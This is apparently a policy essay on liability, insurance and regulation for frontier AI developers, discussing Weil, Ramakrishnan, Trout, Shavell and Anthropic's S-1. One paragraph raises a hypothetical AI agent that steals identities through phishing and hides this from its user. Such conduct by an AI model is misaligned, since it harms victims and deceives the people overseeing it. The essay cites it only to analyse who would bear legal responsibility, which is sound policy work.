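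Approval could easily make developers more confident about what courts will demand. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that even voluntary AI standards already carry legal force in the United States, because courts judge negligence by reasonable practice. A level of risk that the government had formally accepted would presumably carry more weight. But a negligence case is usually about a particular precaution, and approval of a total level of risk is little evidence that any one precaution was unnecessary. A victim's lawyer could still ask why the developer in the first section's example hadn't bought the $200,000 safeguard. The developer would have a better answer if the regulator had approved a list of safeguards that left this one out.

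For some harms, guesses about what courts will demand may hardly matter. Kolstad and colleagues suggested using regulation alone when victims have no chance of winning a lawsuit. They thought this might be the case when a harm is so new that nobody understands its effects, even if people suspect it could be catastrophic.

### Strict liability and the decision to build

Strict liability would make the court's standard irrelevant. *R(x)* would always be 1, so the developer would minimize *C(x) + A(x)*, the full cost to society.

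Weil's main objection to negligence is that courts ask too narrow a question. If someone driving an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to pedestrians or whether the driver should have bought a lighter car. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) expects courts to treat AI the same way. They would ask whether a developer used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built such a system at all, given how little anyone knows about making it safe. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* likewise says that, under current law, declining to build or deploy a system doesn't count as a reasonable precaution.

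Weil gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to steal people's identities with phishing emails, and it hides this from the user. To win a negligence case, the victims might have to name a precaution that would have prevented the theft, and there may not have been one. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, argues in its summary of a model strict liability bill that even where a better precaution existed, victims would struggle to prove it because the relevant decisions are hidden inside a few companies.

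Weil notes that regulation gives developers little reason to keep improving a system after a government approves it. Whether they do so also depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, a developer would buy the $200,000 safeguard only if it thought a court might require it, but under strict liability it would buy the safeguard regardless, as long as it expected to be sued and to be able to pay.

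Ramakrishnan thinks Weil underestimates negligence. Releasing a model despite a substantial remaining risk is a decision about both how much of an activity to do and how carefully to do it, and courts can treat it as the latter, as they have before. In 2014, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to take. In a 1951 British case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, one judge wrote that people shouldn't play cricket at all on a ground where it creates a substantial risk.

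Ramakrishnan also argues that courts excuse a driver who takes the scenic route because society accepts that kind of risk, whereas it doesn't accept the release of an AI system that might do serious and unpredictable harm. A developer that told a jury it had no way to make its model safer would risk extra damages for recklessness. Ramakrishnan found no AI developer that had tried this defense, and each had instead claimed that it took reasonable precautions.

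These examples show that courts can examine a decision to release a model, but not that they usually will. The defenses so far don't settle the matter either. A claim to have taken reasonable precautions is most likely to succeed when nobody knows of any better ones, and that is the case that worries Weil. Ramakrishnan accepts that judges sometimes dismiss challenges to an activity as a whole, partly because they defer to policy decisions by other branches of government. A government's approval of a model's remaining risk would be such a decision. So Weil's argument is probably stronger where regulators approve risk levels. There, a court might still ask about a missing safeguard, but it would be less likely to say that the developer shouldn't have released the model.

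### Benefits that go to other people

Ramakrishnan's main argument against strict liability is that it makes developers bear all the harm from their models while other people receive many of the benefits. Suppose releasing a model would earn its developer $30 million, bring other people $20 million in benefits and cause $40 million of expected harm. The release would be worth a net $10 million to society, but under strict liability the developer would lose $10 million, so it wouldn't release the model. Under negligence, a court that weighed everyone's benefits would consider the release reasonable. If other people gained only $5 million, the same court could find the release negligent.

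The problem is worse for general-purpose models because people can use the same ability for useful or dangerous purposes. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. It would be strange to hold the developer liable just because its model teaches well. A developer that had to pay damages whenever someone used its model's information about safe drug doses to harm themselves would train the model to refuse such questions too often.

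In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) answers that governments should support these benefits with grants, tax credits or prizes instead of excusing developers from paying for harm. Shavell has also argued that, in principle, strict liability combined with subsidies is better than negligence. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change how a model responds to a particular question. Even a heavily subsidized developer would save money by making its model refuse to write useful code that a few people might misuse. Only a subsidy for particular abilities in particular circumstances would help, and governments are unlikely to manage one well.

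Much of this disagreement is about how often developers can reduce harm without making their models less useful. Weil thinks that if they often can, strict liability will mostly push them to do so. That seems more plausible for securing a model against theft than for deciding whether to answer a medical question. Strict liability would therefore do the least damage if it covered only abilities that are much more dangerous than useful, such as designing new pathogens.

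Some lawyers want to apply strict liability to frontier AI by extending the existing rule for abnormally dangerous activities. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* argues that the rule suits activities that remain seriously risky even when everyone takes reasonable care. Ramakrishnan objects that courts have generally applied it to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. It would also be hard to say which abilities qualify. The ability to attack a power grid without human help might, but the ability to find flaws in complicated software is less clear, because defenders need it too. To draw the line, a court would have to weigh risks against benefits, as it already does under negligence. Ramakrishnan adds that strict liability gives developers worse incentives when the harm could bankrupt them.

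In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) would choose among negligence, products liability, strict liability and new legislation according to the use of AI and the type of harm, rather than apply a single rule.

### When a model plainly malfunctions

Ramakrishnan thinks negligence is too hard for some victims to prove. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to commit suicide, the family shouldn't have to find an expert who can explain what the developer did wrong. Such experts are expensive and hard to find. Many have worked for the leading developers and may still own shares in them, or depend on them for access to their models.

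Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a malfunction doctrine. Showing that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way would be enough for a victim to take the case to a jury, which could infer that the developer was negligent. Courts already allow similar inferences from some accidents and defective products. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

Courts could treat an AI system's behavior as a malfunction if the same behavior by a person would be a serious crime or an intentional wrong, or if it violated a clear expectation of safety. Encouraging suicide would count under either test, but suggesting a plausible diagnosis that turned out to be wrong would not. In terms of Kolstad and colleagues' model, this doctrine would raise the chance that a careless developer has to pay, but the developer would still have to guess what a jury would consider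 reasonable.

How courts define a malfunction greatly affects developers' liability. *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (Geistfeld 2026) criticizes an influential definition in products liability, under which a product malfunctions if it departs from what its maker intended. Developers often write safety goals as outcomes, such as "do not crash", so under this definition every failure would count as a malfunction, however good the design. Geistfeld calls the result a "perfection tax" on safety measures. Ramakrishnan's tests largely avoid this problem because they depend on how the model behaved and what people could expect of it.

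Ramakrishnan's proposal is closer to Weil's position than the rest of their dispute suggests. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill that would make a developer liable if its model did something that would be a legal wrong had a person done it. The bill would apply only if neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could have foreseen the act. The phishing agent would meet that test, and it would probably also count as a malfunction under Ramakrishnan's doctrine. Courts rarely allow negligence claims for purely financial losses, so they would also have to change that rule before the victims could sue for negligence, as Ramakrishnan proposes. A developer that proved it had taken reasonable care would owe the victims nothing under Ramakrishnan's approach, but would still have to pay under the Rhode Island bill.

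## Harm greater than the developer can pay

Strict liability and negligence both work by threatening a company with losing money, and a company can't lose more money than it has. Economists call an injurer judgment-proof if it can't pay in full for the harm it is liable for. The term covers penniless drivers, but also rich companies whose products could do more harm than the companies could pay for.

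### Too little care and too much activity

In Shavell's model of regulation and liability, companies take too little care because harm beyond their assets doesn't affect their decisions. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) added that injurers who can't pay for all the harm they cause take part in risky activities too often.

Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that could build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. Suppose the plant would save the utility $2 million a year compared with burning coal, and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that does $5 billion of harm. Expected harm is $5 million a year, so society is better off without the plant. But the utility can lose only its $100 million in assets, so it expects to pay only $100,000 a year for accidents and builds the plant. In general, if an owner spends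 *x* on precautions and an accident causing harm *h* then has probability *p(x)*, an activity that brings the owner a benefit *b* is worthwhile to society when *b > x + p(x)h*. An owner with assets *y* smaller than *h* will go ahead whenever *b > x + p(x)y*.

Safety regulation can correct the lack of care, but Shavell pointed out that it doesn't correct the excess activity, because a company that follows the rules still doesn't pay for the harm that remains. A government that approves each AI model before release has more control, since it can refuse. But suppose it approves any model with no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. Each approved model could then add $1 billion a year of expected harm, and a developer that would pay only a fraction of this has little reason to release two models instead of ten. A limit on each developer's total risk would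 deal with this better than a limit on each model's risk.

Shavell also found that negligence reduces the shortage of care, because a careful company owes nothing. The company in Shavell's numerical example could do $100,000 of harm and should spend $92.10 on care. If it had $40,000, strict liability would lead it to spend only $82.94, leaving $25 of expected harm instead of $10. Under negligence it would spend the full $92.10, because falling short would cost it at least $92.94 in care and expected liability. This advantage disappears if the company has less than about $37,000.

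### Running out of money and escaping suit

A company might also avoid paying because nobody sues it successfully. Economists long treated this as the same problem as a lack of money. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, showed that the two can affect care differently. Limited assets cap what a company pays, so it pays in full for small harms and nothing extra for harms above the cap. A chance of escaping suit discounts the company's expected payment for every harm, large or small.

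If care only makes accidents less likely, a low chance of being sued and an inability to pay for all the harm have the same effect on a company's incentive to take care. A company that victims successfully sue a quarter of the time behaves like one that they always successfully sue but that can pay for only a quarter of the harm. The effects differ if care instead reduces the size of the harm. The company then minimizes *x + q·p·min(h(x), y)*, where *x* is its spending on care, *q* is the chance of a successful suit, *p* is the fixed chance of an accident, *h(x)* is the harm given that spending, and *y* is the most the company can pay.

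Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. For $300 million, the developer could install a system that would shut the model down quickly and limit the harm to $20 billion. That would reduce expected harm by $800 million, so the developer should buy it. The table shows how much money the developer must have before it would buy the system.

| Liability rule | Victims always sue | Victims sue half the time |
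|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $50 billion | $80 billion |
| Negligence | $30 billion | $60 billion |

A developer with $40 billion could pay for the smaller disaster twice over. Yet under strict liability it wouldn't buy the shutdown system, because the system would reduce its expected payment by only $200 million (1% of the difference between its $40 billion and the smaller disaster's $20 billion). Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan found that a cap on payment leads injurers to take either the right amount of care or none, whereas a chance of escaping suit reduces their care more gradually.

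When some harms never lead to lawsuits, courts can compensate by awarding larger damages in the cases that are brought, as in Schmitz's model, but larger damages have no effect on a company that has already lost all its assets.

### How AI developers could escape suit

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan list several reasons why injurers escape liability: victims can't find them, can't prove what caused the harm, miss a legal deadline or have claims too small to be worth pursuing. Most of these have a close equivalent in AI.

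When a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the criminal is the obvious person to sue, but may be untraceable or too poor to pay. To recover anything from the developer, the hospital has to convince a court that the developer shares responsibility for someone else's crime. Ramakrishnan raises the possibility that judges should often dismiss claims over widely useful abilities at an early stage, because even negligence suits could discourage developers from releasing them. Ramakrishnan would still allow some claims, such as one against a developer that ignored readily available monitoring that would have detected a suicidal user's distress. Frequent dismissals would protect useful models but weaken developers' incentive to guard against misuse.

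Other harms are hard to trace to a particular model. If five models could equally well have written a piece of malware, each has a 20% chance of being the source, and a court that requires proof on the balance of probabilities would hold none of the developers liable. Trout (2025), who works at a start-up that insures AI, adds in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that developers are unlikely to be liable under current law for many harms that arise when large numbers of AI agents interact, because nobody could tell whose agent caused them.

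A harm can also be large in total but small for each victim. If a faulty model costs 100 million people $30 each, the harm is $3 billion, but each loss is too small to justify hiring a lawyer. A class action can combine such claims if victims notice the loss and their cases are similar enough.

Finally, a disaster could kill most of the people who might sue or leave no working court to hear them. The developer would then pay nothing, however rich it was and whatever damages the law allowed. The threat of liability could therefore be weaker for worse disasters. Suppose a developer has $100 billion, which is the most it can pay. If it expects victims of a $50 billion disaster to win 80% of the time, its expected payment is $40 billion. If courts have only a 20% chance of still functioning after a $10 trillion disaster, its expected payment is at most $20 billion.

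The people who run the developer would also suffer in such a disaster, so they have a reason to prevent it even without liability. The better argument for liability is that it encourages precautions against lesser disasters, and these precautions, such as protection against theft, may also reduce the risk of worse ones. Trout expects this to the extent that the two risks are correlated, which seems less likely for a danger that first appears in a much more capable model.

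### Two ways to release a model

Ramakrishnan uses the judgment-proof problem to argue for negligence over strict liability. In the main example, a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a powerful model in two ways, each with a 1% chance of disaster. The safer release could do $1 trillion of property damage and the riskier one $5 trillion, but the riskier one will be considerably more profitable if nothing goes wrong.

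Suppose the developer has $500 billion. Under strict liability, its expected loss is $5 billion for either release, so the extra $4 trillion of possible damage makes no difference to it. It therefore chooses the more profitable release, which adds $40 billion of expected harm.

Under negligence, the developer might escape liability by choosing the safer release. If the safer release would certainly satisfy a court and the riskier one certainly wouldn't, choosing the safer one saves the developer $5 billion. The developer will then choose the riskier release only if it earns more than $5 billion extra. This is an improvement, but the developer still makes the wrong choice when the riskier release would bring between $5 billion and $40 billion of extra benefit. The incentive is weaker if the developer doubts that a jury would call it careful after $1 trillion of damage. If the safer release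 raised its chance of escaping liability by only 20 percentage points, choosing it would save $1 billion.

Ramakrishnan's second example is a developer with $5 billion that could cause $200 billion of harm. The developer can choose among three sets of safety measures, and the chance of disaster is 2% without any of them. The last two columns of the table follow from these figures.

| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of disaster | Developer's total cost if liable | Society's total cost |
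|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The comprehensive measures are best for society, but under strict liability the developer would choose the basic ones. Ramakrishnan writes that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the advanced and comprehensive measures. With these numbers, that is true only of the advanced measures. If a court would accept them as reasonable, the developer would pay $50 million for them and owe nothing, which is cheaper than the basic measures at $60 million. But if a court would accept only the comprehensive measures, the developer would do better to buy the basic ones and risk losing everything. The developer would therefore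 take more precautions under the less demanding standard. It would pay for the comprehensive measures only if it had about $30 billion or more to lose.

Even the incentive to buy the advanced measures could disappear. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan note that a careless injurer can escape liability by showing that the accident would have happened anyway. Half of the disasters that the basic measures fail to prevent would also have happened with the advanced ones. If the developer had to pay only for the other half, the basic measures would cost it $35 million in total, and it would choose them. They find that when injurers can escape liability this way, negligence works no better than strict liability if care only reduces the chance of an accident. It keeps its advantage if care reduces the size of the harm, as in the choice between the two releases. A developer might struggle to prove that a particular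 disaster was unavoidable, so the problem is probably smaller in practice than in the model.

Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability could reduce the influence of a developer's chief lawyer. Under negligence, the lawyer can tell the company's leaders that careful testing might save it from bankruptcy. Under strict liability the lawyer can't say this, so decisions may fall to businesspeople and programmers who pay less attention to such risks.

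### Why a struggling company may gamble

A company close to failing has even less to lose than its assets suggest. Suppose a developer has fallen behind its rivals. If it tests its next model properly, it has a 10% chance of catching up and becoming worth $100 billion, and will otherwise fail. If it skips the tests and releases the model early, its chance of catching up rises to 30%, but there is also a 3% chance of a $1 trillion disaster. Skipping the tests gains the owners $20 billion on average, and the risk of disaster costs them at most $3 billion. Other people bear nearly all of the $30 billion in expected harm. Much of the owners' gain would also come from taking customers from rivals, so it isn't a gain to society.

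Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which the owners of a bankrupt company lose its future profits as well as its present assets. A company with good prospects may therefore take even more care than society would want if lawsuits are the main threat to its survival. If the main threat is poor profits, it takes less care than the judgment-proof problem alone would cause, because spending on safety makes failure more likely. Trout thinks many AI start-ups fear falling behind more than a rare disaster.

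The threat of ruin may make leading developers more careful but have little effect on struggling ones. This is a serious weakness when harm depends mostly on the least careful developer.

A leading developer may also fear falling behind. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the document Anthropic published before selling shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) highlights the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic was already profitable, so the claim reflects fear about the future more than present financial trouble.

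### How much developers could pay

In 2025, Trout asked whether frontier developers could pay a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that private insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller start-ups probably couldn't. OpenAI and Anthropic might have been able to pay if investors had given them more money.

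Trout valued Anthropic at about $60 billion, but by October 2026 the company had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz. If its stock market listing in November raised another $81 billion at a valuation of $1.75 trillion, and all the proceeds went to the company, it would have about $210 billion. That is about ten times Trout's $20 billion, but only about a fifth of the damage from the smaller disaster in Ramakrishnan's example.

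Victims couldn't collect the company's $1.75 trillion market value. That figure is what investors think its future profits are worth, and most of it isn't money the company holds. Shareholders generally aren't liable for a company's debts, so victims could take only what the company itself owns. The company could try to raise money by selling more shares, but few people would want them after its model had caused a catastrophe, because customers might leave and governments might shut its models down.

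Its other assets might not be worth much either. Trout notes that start-ups' assets are mostly software, know-how and staff. Software and know-how can be hard to sell in a bankruptcy, and employees in California are free to leave for a competitor. Victims would also have to share what was left with other creditors. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If suppliers could claim half of that for broken contracts, and victims claimed $1 trillion, then $210 billion would pay both groups about 15 cents on the dollar.

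A developer's incentive to be careful depends more on what its owners, including founders and employees with shares, could lose than on what victims could collect. Suppose that a $1 trillion disaster would reduce the company's value from $1.75 trillion to $300 billion even without liability, because customers would leave and governments would intervene. The prospect of losing $1.45 trillion would already give the owners a powerful reason to be careful. Liability could add at most the loss of the remaining $300 billion.

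A rough example shows how much liability could add to an approved risk level. Suppose a government has approved a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a disaster that would do $1 trillion of harm, and a further safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard would reduce expected harm by $500 million a year, but liability would add at most $150 million a year to the developer's own benefit from it. By itself, then, liability would give the developer a financial reason to adopt only safeguards that prevent more than three dollars of harm for each dollar they cost. A regulator that had weighed costs against benefits should already have required most of those, unless the approved level was out of date. Liability would matter more if the owners expected the share price to survive a disaster.

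Insurance may not cover the losses that a developer can't pay. Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). It also told them that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

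Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, criticizes Anthropic for writing little about the risks to everyone else. That is to be expected in a document for investors, and it reflects the judgment-proof problem. Once a disaster has made the shares worthless, shareholders lose nothing more on their investment if the harm to the public grows.

### Competition and expected bailouts

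Trout was surprised to conclude that a lack of money is not the main reason frontier developers take too little care. As an informal test, Trout asks whether Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. Trout guesses that they wouldn't, and partly blames competition.

Competition encourages some kinds of safety. A chatbot that invents facts loses customers, so developers work hard to fix the problem. But customers don't notice when a rare catastrophe becomes less likely, so preventing one wins little business. Safety research is also expensive to begin, and rivals can copy the results. As evidence that this research is neglected, Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers wanted it to have a higher priority. More respondents said it should be prioritized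 "much more" when the examples of safety research left out everyday problems like biased decisions.

Anthropic's filing offers some support for this view. Mowshowitz takes it to mean that Anthropic won't slow development unless the whole industry does, and EconoTimes reported a warning that extra safety testing could hurt the company's competitive position.

Liability can still be effective when developers compete, because if every developer had to pay in full for the harm it caused, each would face the same price for carelessness. But Trout also points out that many industry leaders seem to believe that whoever builds human-level AI first will decide humanity's future. The threat of damages may do little to deter someone who believes that, even if they can pay.

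Trout's conclusion also depends on the $20 billion test, which is based on what insurers could cover, not on how much harm a model could do. The richest developers' limited ability to pay is a minor problem if the harm is $20 billion, but a serious one for all of them if it is $1 trillion.

Developers may also expect the government to rescue them. Trout thinks this is plausible if a disaster is large enough to demand an emergency response and the industry has become too important to lose. The government could offer cheap loans, contracts, emergency services or payments to victims. Such help seems to have been quite limited after the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill in 2010, although the companies responsible relied on the government's emergency response. Trout adds that a disaster might instead provoke a regulatory backlash, which would make a bailout less likely.

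How much a rescue weakens incentives depends on who benefits. If the government compensates victims and then recovers the money from the developer, the developer has as much reason to be careful as before. If the government lends the developer enough to survive, shareholders keep part of what they would otherwise have lost. A government could avoid this by keeping essential AI services running under new owners while the old shareholders lose their entire investment, but developers would have to believe before the disaster that it would do so.

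## Insurance, asset requirements and punitive damages

Suppose a developer has $200 billion to lose, and its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. Expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer expects to pay only $200 million of it. To close this gap, a government could make developers hold more money or buy insurance before they release a model. When a model causes a smaller harm that its developer can pay for, courts could also add punitive damages for the risk of a disaster.

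### Requiring assets or insurance

Many governments require drivers, as well as companies that transport hazardous waste, to show that they could pay for an accident. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares two versions of this rule. An asset requirement allows only those who own at least a certain amount to take part in the activity. An insurance requirement also allows those who own less, if they buy enough insurance to cover the shortfall.

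An asset requirement keeps out the people with the least to lose, who would also be the least careful. But it doesn't make the remaining people more careful, and it can exclude worthwhile activity. In one of Shavell's examples, put into dollars, an activity has a 10% chance of doing $100,000 of harm however careful people are. It is worth $15,000 to some people and $5,000 to others. Expected harm is $10,000, so only people who gain $15,000 should take part. Requiring $50,000 in assets achieves this among people who meet the requirement, because they expect to pay at least $5,000 for accidents, which deters those who would gain only $5,000. But it also excludes everyone with less than $50,000, including those who would gain $15,000.

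For this reason, the best asset requirement is always lower than the harm. Someone with $99,000 already faces nearly the full cost of a $100,000 accident, so admitting them does little damage and allows some worthwhile activity. Full insurance works better in this example, because anyone with $10,000 can pay the premium and only those who gain $15,000 will want to.

Insurance can also make people more careful, if the insurer can see what precautions they take. Suppose someone has $100,000 and could do $1 million of harm. A precaution that lowers the chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points saves them $100 in expected liability. If they had to buy $500,000 of cover, the same precaution would cut their premium by $500. Shavell proves that when insurers can observe care, the best insurance requirement always beats the best asset requirement.

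When insurers can't observe how careful their customers are, insurance can make people more careless, which economists call moral hazard. The familiar kind arises because the insurer pays for damage the customer would otherwise have paid for. Shavell describes a second kind, in which people whom an accident would bankrupt with or without insurance take less care because paying the premium leaves them with less to lose.

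In another of Shavell's examples, this changes whether someone takes a precaution. The precaution costs $2,490 and cuts the chance of a $100,000 accident from 15% to 10%. Someone with $50,000 in assets takes it because it reduces their expected liability by $2,500. If they must have $80,000 in assets and insurance cover combined, they need about $35,300 of cover, which costs about $5,300. They then have only about $44,700 left to lose, so they skip the precaution because it would save them only about $2,240.

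Insurance has to be compulsory because people who can't pay for all the harm they might do are better off without it. Someone with $10,000 who has a 10% chance of doing $50,000 of harm expects to lose $1,000. If they buy $1,000 of cover for $100, their expected loss rises to $1,090, because the premium pays for harm the victim would otherwise have borne.

Shavell models individuals, but he also explains how his results change for companies. A company can borrow against future profits to pay its premium, so compulsory insurance is less likely to shut out worthwhile business. If insurers can observe how much care a company takes, requiring full cover is then the best rule for harm to strangers. Harm to a company's own customers is different, because customers who understand the risk will pay less for a dangerous product.

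An asset requirement of $1 trillion would probably shut out every frontier AI developer. A requirement of $100 billion would shut out most start-ups without making the developer in the opening example any more careful. It might lead some companies to raise more capital, which would give them more to lose. The economists Evans and Gilpatric prefer asset requirements for companies in financial trouble, but Trout objects that a higher minimum would put more companies at risk of closing.

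Full insurance is impossible too. Cover for one company is limited to about $20 billion, and Trout notes that all American property and casualty insurers together had a surplus of only about $1.1 trillion. Weil prefers cover that pays out only after the developer's own money has run out, because it leaves that money at risk. If the developer in the opening example bought $20 billion of such cover on top of its own $200 billion, a fair premium would be $20 million a year. A safeguard that halved the risk would cut the premium by $10 million but reduce the expected harm to the developer and others by $500 million. Premiums alone therefore give developers little incentive to prevent the largest disasters, and the case for insurance rests mainly on what else insurers do.

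### Insurers as private regulators

Insurers have often made their customers safer. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) gives the examples of fire insurers that encouraged Philadelphians to build in brick and car insurers that paid for crash ratings and lobbied for airbags. An insurer can inspect a customer, refuse coverage without certain safeguards, or refuse to pay if the customer broke the policy's terms.

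Trout's earlier paper sets out a two-step test for whether these efforts outweigh moral hazard. One step is to ask how far a company's incentives fall short, because insurers can't improve the level of care at a company that already takes the right amount. The other is to ask whether insurers have the means and the motive to correct the shortfall.

Trout works for the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Trout states that the research came before the job and that AIUC didn't fund it, but Trout had also consulted for the company and wrote *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* with its founders, Dattani and Kvist. A law requiring developers to buy insurance could help companies like AIUC, though Trout finds little reason to require it for ordinary product failures, the market in which such start-ups have sold cover so far.

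On the first step, Trout thinks frontier AI has a lot of room for improvement. Some of the reasons, such as competition, apply to liability in general, but others are problems that an insurer might be especially good at solving. For instance, an insurer that covers several developers would still benefit when one copied another's safety research. Developers also share a reputation. The backlash after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 hurt the whole American nuclear industry, and a careless AI developer could hurt its competitors in the same way.

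Insurers could also help correct developers' overconfidence, because they have more experience with rare disasters and regulators make them plan for bad years. European insurers, for example, must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst 0.5% of years. Trout expects insurers to impose a minimum level of safety on all developers in the race, but not to end the race itself.

The second step gives a more mixed result. Insurers give the most attention to a few large customers, and people in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more scrutiny than smaller ones. Insurers also work harder on catastrophic risks, because they can't wait for losses before adjusting their prices. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. It seems to reduce large spills, but sometimes makes small, frequent pollution worse.

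But insurers struggle with harms that appear decades after their cause, as with asbestos, and with criminals who adapt to defenses. They also find it hard to price a risk when the technology or the law keeps changing. Insurers handle many of the harms that frontier models could cause poorly, even though they are good at monitoring customers like frontier developers.

The liability rule also affects insurers' incentives. Under negligence, an insurer can reduce its losses by making its customers safer or by helping them avoid blame. An insurer that covered the whole industry might even resist a better safety technique, because courts could start to expect all its customers to use it. Strict liability removes this incentive, so Trout favors it for a narrow set of catastrophes.

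In an abstract on LexBlog, Geistfeld points out that many victims already have health insurance or similar cover. Wider strict liability would make companies insure the same injuries again and pass on the cost in higher prices, which could outweigh the gain in safety. This objection is stronger for ordinary injuries than for an AI catastrophe, because few people have personal insurance that would cover their losses in a catastrophe.

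Insurance can't fully replace liability. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), the Institute for Law & AI's comments on California's plans for frontier AI, disputes the suggestion that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs they cause. A liability insurer pays only what its customer owes, so if the developer owes nothing, the insurer has no reason to worry about the harm.

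### A narrow mandate for catastrophes

Trout warns against a law requiring many AI businesses to buy about $100 million of general cover. Competing insurers would do little to investigate each customer, and would exclude catastrophes if the law let them. The largest developers would use captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. A captive might satisfy the law, but it wouldn't be an independent check.

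Trout would instead require only the few developers at the frontier to buy insurance, and only against specific catastrophes. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover from a financially strong insurer, and a captive insurer (one owned by the company it insures) wouldn't qualify. Policies couldn't exclude chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harms, attacks on critical infrastructure, or failures caused by large numbers of AI agents.

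Insurers told Trout they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover, at an annual price of 6% to 10% of the amount insured. They probably wouldn't sell cover above about $500 million. Trout would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Developers would have a say in each other's safety standards and could lend the mutual their engineers. If they didn't form one, the government could make insurers create a joint pool, which would probably charge more.

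At 8%, a $2 billion policy would cost $160 million a year. The fair price for a 1 in 1,000 risk of paying the full amount is only $2 million, so the developer would mostly be paying for the insurer's uncertainty. Making the model safer would save the developer little unless it could convince the insurer. But if good evidence of safety persuaded the insurer to halve its price, the developer would save $80 million a year. Such a policy might therefore do more to make developers demonstrate safety than to make them pay for the harm that remains. That evidence would help a regulator decide whether a model meets an approved risk level.

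### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power is the best precedent for Trout's proposal. In the 1950s, American electricity companies were unwilling to build reactors without affordable insurance, which insurers would not sell. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required plant operators to buy insurance, made them liable for accidents, and committed government money to losses above the insured amount. Insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, to provide the cover. Congress later replaced most of the government's commitment with a second layer of cover, to which every operator must contribute after a major accident at any plant.

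The pool employs nuclear engineers, inspects reactors and charges more for those it considers riskier. Its ratings correlate with the findings of the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. The latest government study at the time had estimated once in 20,000 years. In 1992, researchers compared both estimates with actual events and found that the insurers' was closer.

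This is encouraging for a system of approved risk levels, because a government could compare its own estimate with that of an insurer, who would lose money by being wrong. But when insurers charge extra for uncertainty, their premiums overstate the risk they expect, so they may have been right partly by luck.

The pool's insurance of the Three Mile Island plant did not prevent the accident there. Operators already had to help pay for each other's accidents, but this hadn't made them police each other. After the accident they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades plants, and a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. The mutual insures only members of the institute and uses the institute's inspections to set premiums. According to Trout, serious safety incidents have since fallen by more than 90%.

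Trout takes the comparison between the pool and the mutual as evidence that mutuals are better at preventing accidents. The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the mutual mainly insures operators against damage to their own plants and the cost of outages, which they already have a strong reason to prevent. An AI mutual would have to insure harm to strangers, which its members might prefer to ignore.

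The government's role also makes it hard to tell how much the insurers achieved. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a plant, and the operators' institute relied on that power. The institute once forced out the leaders of a badly run company by leaking damaging information to the commission. The insurers did not take on the largest risks either. After inflation, the pool's maximum coverage has barely grown since 1957. The precedent therefore supports using insurers as additional inspectors alongside a strong regulator, but it provides little evidence on whether they could do the job alone.

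### The warning from cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, think a better comparison is cyber insurance, which pays for losses from hacking and other computer failures. In their view, cyber insurers have mostly failed to make their customers more secure.

One reason is a lack of data. Companies didn't have to report most attacks, and many kept quiet to protect their reputations. Even insurers' own records became outdated as attackers changed their methods. After a wave of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. AI harms could be even harder to count, since victims may not know that a model was involved.

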